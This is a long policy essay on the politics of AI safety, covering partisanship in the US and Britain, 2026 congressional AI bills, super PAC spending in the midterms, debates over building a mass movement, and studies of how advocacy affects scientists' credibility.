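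So opponents can make an issue partisan whatever its advocates do. The essay largely accepts this, since it says the industry spent decades and billions associating climate policy with the left. Following the essay's advice can give opponents less material to use, but it can't stop an investor from funding attacks on a law that would cost him money. The advice is still worth following if an organisation loses little by doing so, as when it takes no position on the Middle East.

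Keeping AI safety separate from another cause has greater drawbacks when that cause is connected to AI. One commenter on the essay, citing Ngo's sociopolitical thinking, replied that many people in AI safety see their various causes as a single problem with a common root, such as the failure of people and countries to coordinate. Whether a cause counts as a hobby then depends on which danger someone is trying to prevent. Judicial independence matters a great deal to a researcher who worries about a president using AI to stay in power, because a court might stop the president, but it is irrelevant to a researcher who worries only about AI systems escaping control.

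A useful test of a political position is whether the organisation taking it can explain which harm from AI it would help prevent, and how. A group working to prevent AI-enabled coups could defend a statement about courts that way, though not one about housing. The statement about courts would still anger some people, and the group would have to decide whether making it was worth that reaction.

Another commenter thought that avoiding the left had already badly harmed the field. The commenter argued that if people worried about AI had shared more of the left's suspicion of commercial motives, they would have opposed the AI companies from outside instead of joining them. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes the left a poor ally for people who think AI could transform the world. The commenter named two left-wing writers who had warned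 that AI could kill everyone, but a third participant read these warnings as rhetorical flourishes in complaints about culture. The essay's author granted that some prominent people on the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders, take extinction seriously.

The history of RLHF and ChatGPT gives some support to the commenter's complaint, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of companies, which doesn't require joining the left. Many conservatives distrust big technology companies too. The author listed several Republicans who worry about AI, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis. The value of an alliance with the left would also have depended on which party was in power. It would have looked bad in 2025 and better after the midterms, though Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes.

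### The price of staying neutral

Silence about politics can also leave a movement badly informed. The 2025 EA Forum post that called politics a blind spot argued this in general terms, and its readers gave an example from foreign aid. Early in 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk, cut American aid drastically and surprised much of the movement. In September 2024, after an hour or two of research, one participant had predicted large cuts and estimated that international aid would receive about $16 billion more over four years under Harris than under Trump.

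Another reader doubted that more attention to politics would have prevented the cuts, since even friendly members of Congress could have done little. The participant agreed that it might have helped only slightly, but thought that charities that had planned for large cuts might have saved parts of PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV. An AI safety organisation could similarly plan for losing access to a government testing institute, but it would need someone willing to say how likely that loss was under each party.

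*There may have been a time when EA's should have stayed out*, a reply to the same post, went much further, arguing that stopping Trump was the most important task in the world and that nobody could coherently support both him and effective altruism. Others objected that committing the whole movement to opposing him would probably have failed and would have made him an enemy. A loyalty test like this in AI safety would also exclude the Republicans whose votes a bill needs.

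One reader suggested a quota, so that posts favouring each party would appear equally often. But few Republicans belong to the movement, and if every subject became partisan, the quota would cover everything. The participant who had predicted the aid cuts preferred that people who discuss party politics make clear they aren't speaking for the movement. This can be reconciled with the second-cause essay, because an analyst can publish a forecast of what each candidate would do about AI testing without telling anyone how to vote, and an organisation's spokesperson can stay quiet about everything else. Some readers will call the forecast partisan anyway, particularly if it favours one side.

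### What politicians have done

The 2025 fight over state AI laws can look like proof that AI safety has support in both parties. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on these laws into Trump's main budget bill, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise, but Blackburn abandoned it in less than a day. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and even Cruz voted with the majority.

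A vote like that is weak evidence of how worried senators are about catastrophe. Some wanted to protect children online or musicians from imitation, and others disliked the federal government overruling the states. According to NOTUS, the proposal had attracted so much criticism that Senate Republicans had almost no choice in how to vote. The Senate was also united on climate in 1997, when it voted 95–0 to oppose any treaty that spared developing countries from limits on emissions, but the parties still moved apart on the issue afterwards.

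The defeat didn't change the administration's mind either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has written one of the main AI safety bills, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the White House tried to put the same ban into a defence bill. After that attempt failed, Trump issued his December order against state AI laws.

JD Vance gave Republicans a clear position to follow in his Paris speech in February 2025, when he set out four priorities instead of AI safety. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists them as American leadership, resistance to excessive regulation, AI free of ideological censorship, and benefits for workers. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out smaller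 competitors.

Republicans could take two different cues from Vance's position. Those who mainly dislike regulation will oppose safety laws, but those who mainly distrust the big AI companies could support strict rules for those companies alone, roughly as Hawley has done.

Members of Congress have nonetheless become more divided by party over AI. In June 2026, NOTUS classified 256 of them by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting back cooperation. The public may be dividing too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that supporters of the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different views two years later.

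The survey exaggerates the division over safety, because it measured attitudes to AI in general. A senator can be enthusiastic about AI in medicine and still want someone to test whether models can help people make bioweapons. The categories were also subjective, as NOTUS acknowledged. After the reporter asked members to check their classification, about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member classified as very positive.

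Members of both parties have sponsored or supported bills to control the most dangerous AI systems. In September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to include a way to shut down their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley already had a bipartisan safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, also said he supported a kill switch (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

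Senators from both parties predicted in September that none of the bills would advance, mainly because Congress had too much else to do. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. A bill that attracts little attention can have plenty of support and still not get a vote.

The two parties were also negotiating over preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced that summer with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would similarly set national safety rules in exchange for limits on state regulation.

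After the midterms, Democrats had less reason to accept such an exchange. By December Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors from both parties, and Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. She writes that safety and transparency rules like those in the original bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" in a Republican Congress.

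This could be the start of a stage in which compromise becomes politically damaging and the stronger party decides it doesn't need to compromise. But the Republican position isn't settled. Trump has resisted strict regulation, yet Hashim and colleagues write that a Democratic bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect put his administration's current practice into law. The White House has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Republicans who follow the president could reasonably argue for or against strict regulation.

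Neither party is united on AI more broadly. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described activists with roots in the conservative Tea Party protesting against data centres while sources close to the administration disowned them. In New York, a progressive state senator was pressing the Democratic governor to extend a one-year pause on new data centres. State legislators haven't divided neatly by party either. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine bills in other states resembling California's and New York's transparency laws. Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties the ninth.

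American politicians have polarised substantially over how much to regulate AI, but much less over whether to control its most dangerous forms. They could easily become as divided over controlling dangerous AI as they are over regulation in general, because a law that lets officials block a dangerous model is also a regulation that costs companies money.

### Britain as a contrast

In Britain, a change of government did much less to divide the parties over AI safety. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, hosted the 2023 summit and set up the AI Safety Institute. Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute, though it later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute does the kind of monitoring that Whittlestone recommends, partly because governments have other uses for the monitoring. Trump also kept the American testing centre under a new name, so the two countries differ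 more in what politicians say about safety than in whether they fund model testing.

Polarisation would also have different effects in Britain, where a government with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law without any opposition votes. A divided Parliament therefore wouldn't block an AI safety bill as a divided US Senate might. But the next government could repeal the law just as easily, so agreement between the parties would still be valuable because it would make repeal less likely.

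British climate policy shows that such agreement can end even after many years. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act in 2008, and Conservative and Labour governments both kept it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Voters haven't fully followed their leaders. A commenter under the second-cause essay cited polling in which almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, supported climate action.

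The British consensus on AI safety is much more recent, and it formed around a research institute that costs companies little. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Companies with a lot to lose from such rules therefore had little reason to start a fight in Parliament.

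## Expert advocacy, mass movements and election money

Sympathetic politicians in both parties are of little use to safety advocates who can't get them to act. Advocates can advise politicians, organise voters to put pressure on them, or spend money on their elections. Each method needs different resources and fails in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | Intended result | Common failure |
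|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advocacy | Specialists, research and contacts in government | Workable rules that officials can adopt quickly | Officials ignore advisers who have no voters behind them, or the next government drops the rules |
| Mass movement | Organisers, volunteers and a simple demand | Politicians who fear losing votes | The movement demands the wrong policy, or another cause takes it over |
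| Election money | Donors and an organisation that can legally spend | Allies in office and caution among opponents | Rivals match the spending, or voters hold it against the candidate |

### Advising officials

Expert advocates work through research, briefings and relationships with officials, without organising the public. Their main asset is access to those officials. A Senate aide with one afternoon to define "frontier model" will phone someone she trusts, and that person's answer may end up in the law.

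Experts can also supply technical detail and update it when the technology changes. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and that computation doesn't count toward the training threshold. An adviser can explain this to an official in one meeting and propose a better measure, without having to persuade thousands of supporters, as the leader of a mass movement would, that the number they campaigned for is out of date.

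Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with transparency rules in Biden's executive order, Britain's testing institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these gains were fragile, since Trump revoked the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

Experts struggle to get strong safety laws enacted by themselves. In California, advocates had the expertise to write two AI safety bills but not enough public support to make the governor sign the stronger one. State senator Scott Wiener got that bill, SB 1047, through both houses in 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and pay for yearly audits. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it without obviously losing support among voters. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, the narrower law on publishing safety protocols.

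Critics blame this weakness on insularity. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose biggest complaints about their community included "being too insular". One of the experts, Daniel Filan of METR, compared the field to a climate movement whose members had founded the three biggest oil companies. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says that outside Silicon Valley and Washington most people respond to the field with "Who are you guys?"

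Insularity deprives the field of both information and votes. Hiring a wider range of experts would help with the information. A content moderator in Nairobi who has spent years looking at traumatic material for an AI company knows things about the industry that a researcher in Berkeley doesn't. But hiring her wouldn't put any electoral pressure on a governor.

### Leicht's case against a movement

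By 2025 some people in the field had decided they needed voters' support. Even Yudkowsky, who had once called politics the mind-killer, was about to publish a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. That September Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good.

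Leicht's main worry is that AI safety lacks a demand that could hold a movement together. People join a movement for a vague idea and a specific policy, and many will feel betrayed if the policy changes. But nobody knows yet which AI policies will be most useful. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Britain's Leave campaign succeeded with a single demand, but its supporters had many reasons for wanting it, and UKIP couldn't keep them afterwards. The safety policies with the best chance of passing, such as protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to draw large numbers of people to a protest.

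A movement also needs to know whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, such as when a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them internally, where outsiders can't watch.

Leicht expects other causes to take over a movement with no clear demand and no visible results. Many recruits would join because of jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and demands on those issues are easier to make. A politician could then satisfy the movement with an AI law that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

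He also thinks that organising the public could make its existing support look fake. He attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws to senators' belief that the opposition was spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 worried people cares little about their votes but treats them as a sign of what millions of others think. They stop being a sign if a foundation recruited them. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded safety groups.

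Finally, protests can discredit researchers by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so a protest may be the first they hear of it. Opponents can then blame researchers for the protesters' worst moments, especially if both groups have the same funders.

Leicht would prefer a collection of narrow groups that speak for particular people. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise over copyright, and workers over their jobs. If one of these groups embarrassed itself, it would do little damage to safety researchers, because few people would think of it as a safety group.

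### The organisers' reply

The organisers in the 2026 essay think Leicht is trying to protect something that has already failed. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He doubts that the field can ever match the industry's money and influence without allies. Customers, workers, investors and voters can put pressure on companies in ways that alignment researchers can't.

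The organisers would therefore start with what already worries people. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, describes an Ohio family in which the father dislikes the AI rules at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman worries most about extinction, but he thinks advocates must take "side roads" to reach that subject. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of one disease, a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

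McCoy's diagnosis covers the danger of concentrated power better than the danger of AI systems escaping control. A publicly owned AI project with excellent labour relations could still build a system that nobody could stop. An organiser who recruits people by warning about concentrated power would have to persuade them separately about loss of control.

Leicht's objection about changing demands is strong against a movement with a technical demand, such as a particular computing threshold. It is weaker against one that wants governments to forbid superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe, because new chips or training methods wouldn't make that demand obsolete. Experts could work out and revise the details while the public demand stayed the same.

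Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, cites the campaign against the British slave trade as a precedent, since it combined work in Parliament with growing public support. But the campaign's founding committee first met in 1787, Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. That is too slow for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

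The fear of capture looks well founded, though capture may be less harmful than Leicht expected. In November 2026 voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. AI safety groups hadn't built that campaign around extinction, and many of the voters were presumably thinking of their electricity bills. Yet Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If the bank is right, local opposition could slow AI more than any safety law has so far. It could also just move construction to other states or countries without making any model safer.

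### PauseAI and ControlAI

The campaign group PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants an international pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. It welcomes anyone who agrees with that policy, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its public safety commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

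ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, briefs legislators and asks the public to write to them. One of its staff briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That would be about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses at Westminster, or less, since some of the supporters sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

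These lists give campaigners something to count, which partly answers Leicht's complaint that a safety movement can't measure its progress. But they only show what politicians are willing to sign, and Labour still hadn't introduced its promised bill by the end of 2025.

The groups have also achieved their best results more by persuading legislators than by drawing crowds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". She and Soares both spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. So far, these campaigns look more like expert advocacy with a bolder demand than like a mass movement, so they offer little evidence about what a real mass movement would do.

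Some activists have tried to get attention without large crowds. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco rally, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it.

### What radicals do to moderates

Social scientists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making them look reasonable, or hurt them if the public thinks moderates and radicals are the same.

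In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg describe two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. When the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. Radical demands didn't have this effect.

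A real protest provides similar evidence. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. This is only a correlation, and people who were already becoming more sympathetic to environmentalism might have paid more attention to the protest.

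Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, one of Ostarek's co-authors, told Transformer about a similar pattern. The public disliked Insulate Britain for blocking roads, and the group itself said it had failed. But it made home insulation a prominent issue, and Social Change Lab's research found that more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Rogers warns that violence can have the opposite effect and bring down a whole movement.

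Research on armed struggle partly supports her. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 campaigns, mostly to overthrow governments. Armed groups fighting alongside a peaceful campaign didn't reliably help or hurt it directly, but they tended to reduce participation, and smaller campaigns fail more often. An online experiment can't detect this effect because participants don't have to decide whether to risk joining a march.

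The results also depend on whether people can tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read about two distinct groups, and Friends of the Earth had existed for half a century before Just Stop Oil. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates under these conditions but doubts that AI safety would meet them, because a movement built by the field would probably share funders with the field's policy organisations.

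The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy, ran into this problem in 2025 when it made Sherman its director of public engagement. Clips then surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said that he regretted his words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

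In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence and intimidation. It already barred members from illegal activity, but a group with an open forum can't choose everyone who posts there.

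### The race for New York's 12th district

People who spend money on elections don't need a mass movement, and they get a result on a known date. The largest election contest over AI so far was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed him. It favours light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, supported him. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

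Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Including other groups, outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the year's most expensive House primary. Estimates vary, perhaps because people count different groups. Leicht gives $19 million for the effort to elect Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis which found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, about 42% of their primary spending.

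Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that Leading the Future's advertisements against him worked, although the group could say that it had defeated its target. Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start. Suppose an observer initially thought the attacks had a 50% chance of being effective, and that Bores had a 90% chance of losing if they were and a 70% chance if they weren't. His defeat should raise her confidence that they were effective to only about 56%.

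The result shows that a safety group can spend nearly twice as much as its opponent and still lose. That should worry donors who hope to win seats for their allies, though Bores might have done worse without Public First's money.

Leading the Future also wanted to discourage other politicians from regulating AI, and the evidence on whether it succeeded is mixed. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI", and the district will still send an advocate of strict regulation to Congress. But Leicht says that congressional leaders have been encouraging members to avoid taking any position on AI, because a race becomes about AI once AI money is spent on it. If so, Public First's spending may also have discouraged members from taking positions.

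### The 2026 midterms

AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage uses a different tracker, which recorded $72.3 million up to 6 November. Of this, groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by groups close to the venture capitalists and others in the industry who oppose regulation.

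Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it finished with just over $20 million unspent. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

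Leading the Future's candidates also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. Gage concludes that the network lost every competitive general election it entered. But Sataua also counts Florida's 25th district as competitive, and the network backed the Democrat who won there, Jared Moskowitz, by about five points. Public First had spent more than $850,000 supporting his Republican opponent.

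Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. Spending on safe seats can make a super PAC look far more successful than it is, as White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. A newsletter credited Fairshake with winning about 92% of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

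Public First had more success with Democrats than with Republicans. Gage lists four Democrats it backed who won, including Wiener, the author of California's safety bills. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Among newer groups, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five in the general election, and all of them lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing.

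Gage names thirteen candidates the two big networks backed in notable races, nine backed by Public First and four by Leading the Future. A prediction that the candidates with safety money would win and those with industry money would lose would have been right about eight of them, while a prediction that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about twelve. Thirteen hand-picked candidates can't prove much, but their results give no reason to credit the money with the victories.

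A swing to the Democrats can't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance also opposed. A local grievance might explain it, so researchers would have to compare his race with similar ones before crediting Guardrails.

Few people who studied the election think AI decided control of Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that industry groups had accused safety groups before the vote of preparing to take credit for other people's wins. In the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #85*) called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

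Money can change politicians' behaviour without changing who wins. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs now that those groups have lost their most prominent race. That would help safety advocates even if the money didn't change the result, because the super PACs' threats influence only politicians who believe them.

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from the company's staff. The network also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which illustrates how a super PAC that supports likely winners to improve its record can end up helping people who disagree with it.

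Safety groups' spending also strongly favoured Democrats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found in late October that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. In a bad year for Republicans, this may have been an efficient way to defeat the industry's allies. But it also gives the Republicans who remain in office a reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and most bills still need some of their votes.

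### A bill the coalition couldn't accept

An advocacy group still has to deal with its allies after a victory. The groups that defeated the moratorium in 2025 included child safety campaigners, trade unions and right-wing populists. They agreed that Congress shouldn't override state AI laws, but on little else.

In 2026 Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act. By Leicht's account, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

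Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. They called preemption unacceptable and said it showed how far the industry had captured the process. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings without discussing what the draft would do for safety, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

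Leicht liked the draft and so isn't neutral, but he credits the groups with a coherent strategy. They thought waiting would help them because public concern was growing and states were passing their own laws. They also needed allies such as unions and child safety groups, which would gain little from tests for bioweapons and could lose state laws they cared about, and so would never accept the exchange. If the safety groups had accepted it, they would have broken up the coalition that had won the 99–1 vote.

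He worries most about how politicians who were watching will react. A legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy may decide that any new idea will bring attack advertisements, and so keep her ideas to herself.

So far events have favoured the groups' decision to wait. After the midterms Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let states exceed a federal minimum (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*). This was the change the groups had wanted on preemption, though the election probably did more to bring it about than their advertisements. Congress hasn't passed the new version.

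Whether waiting was wise depends on how soon the danger comes and how likely the better law is to pass. Suppose the danger from AI amounts to 10 units in each of the next three years. A weak law passed now removes a fifth of the 30-unit total, or 6 units. A law twice as strong that takes effect a year later removes two-fifths of the remaining 20, or 8 units. Waiting is then better only if the stronger law has more than a 75% chance of passing on time. This calculation leaves out whatever the state laws achieve in the meantime, which favours waiting, and the chance to strengthen the weak law later, which favours accepting it.

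### One channel or many

The field may soon have far more money for such fights. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and many of its employees hold shares and worry about AI safety. In "The Flood", written before the listing, Leicht argues that these employees should spread their political money among many separate organisations.

He thinks a few large groups make an easy target, because opponents can raise money against them and portray everyone they support as part of one faction. In New York, Leading the Future's side spent about half as much as Public First's. If safety money instead reached politicians of every kind, none would have much reason to lead a campaign against it.

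Separate groups could also say things that a single group can't. A conservative might listen to an organisation that wants strict security for the most advanced AI and few rules for anything else. A left-wing populist might refuse to work with anyone connected to an AI company. Leicht wants donors to start early by writing down what they care about and promising money to groups that don't exist yet, because a new organisation needs time to earn trust in Washington. He accepts that some of these groups would fight each other, and thinks this is healthy while nobody knows which policy is best.

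Supporters of consolidation argue that scattered groups can't win anything difficult. They say one large organisation can promise a senator real help, keep its message consistent and hold a coalition together through a long negotiation. They add that Democrats will write most technology laws and can't build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion all at once. Donors who accept this argument should back the coalition that includes those groups, even if doing so limits which bills they can support.

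The disagreement is largely about how much money a group needs to be taken seriously. Leicht thinks it needs enough to give some politicians a message that suits them and support when the industry attacks, and that further spending adds little. If that takes $5 million per political camp, $20 million is enough for four camps, but if it takes $20 million per camp, splitting the same money four ways achieves nothing in any of them.

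The midterms don't settle this, but they show how one channel of influence could undermine another. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", while Public First depends heavily on money from Anthropic. If Guardrails succeeds, candidates Public First supports could suffer too. Guardrails also gets money from people who work in the AI industry, according to Gage, so its message could be used against it.

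Separate organisations also need separate donors to persuade anyone that they are independent. A senator who hears from five safety groups will want to know who funds them, and if all five rely on people who got rich from the same company, she can reasonably count them as one group.

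## What studies show about credibility with different audiences

A safety group's credibility depends on its audience. A senator may care a great deal about who funds the group, while an engineer at an AI company may not, as long as the group's tests of her model are accurate. Something that raises the group's credibility with one audience can also lower it with another.

| Audience | What tends to earn trust | What political engagement could cost | Kind of evidence |
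|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Results that others can reproduce | A reputation for objectivity | Surveys of scientists and interviews with them |
| AI ethics scholars | Attention to people AI already harms | Cooperation, if the field's allies include AI companies | Co-authorship counts and published arguments |
| Company staff | Technical accuracy and discretion | Access to models and colleagues | Personal recollections |
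| Officials of each party | Useful advice, and no attacks on them | Meetings with the other party | Anecdotes |
| The public | Expertise and apparently honest motives | Trust among the other party's voters | Experiments and polls |

The column on costs is mostly informed guesswork. Researchers have run good experiments on the public, many of them about climate scientists, but hardly any on the other audiences.

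### Supporting a policy and endorsing a candidate

Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment in which John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) introduced 1,235 Americans to Dave Wilson, a fictional man presented as either a climate scientist or a television weather forecaster. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. Others described the risks, compared two policies, or urged action without saying what kind. Of the two most specific posts, one called for limits on emissions from power plants and the other for more nuclear power plants.

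Only the nuclear post made people trust Wilson less. Just over half of Americans opposed building nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher and colleagues thought some readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. So whether advocacy reduces trust may depend on how people feel about the policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, while 16% wanted federal law to override state AI laws. If Kotcher's result carries over to AI, a safety researcher risks losing little trust by calling for the off switch, but more by calling for federal law to override state laws.

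The experiment could have missed small losses of trust, because about 206 people read each post. A comparison between groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but often won't detect one half as large. The experiment also didn't test op-eds, rallies or advocacy by institutions, as Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* points out. One of Kotcher's co-authors adds in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that none of the posts was openly partisan, and that conservatives trusted Wilson less whichever post they read.

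*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) tested how 2,856 Americans responded to scientists who supported climate protests. Participants read about either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist endorsed the protest in some versions and joined it in others, and in the rest only ordinary citizens took part. Participants' trust in environmental scientists in general was about the same in every version, and they trusted the scientist who joined about as much as the one who only endorsed. The scientist's involvement didn't make participants more supportive of activists or less supportive of oil and gas drilling. No version described the same scientist staying out of the matter, so the experiment can't show how much trust, if any, the scientist lost by endorsing the protest.

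Advocacy can even raise a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch people a scientist's text about replacing garden paving with plants. Readers rated the scientist slightly more credible when the text urged them to do it than when it stuck to the facts. However, advocacy tended to increase trust among people who worried a lot about climate change and reduce it among those who worried little. The effect was small, but it might be larger for AI laws, which could easily become more divisive than garden paving.

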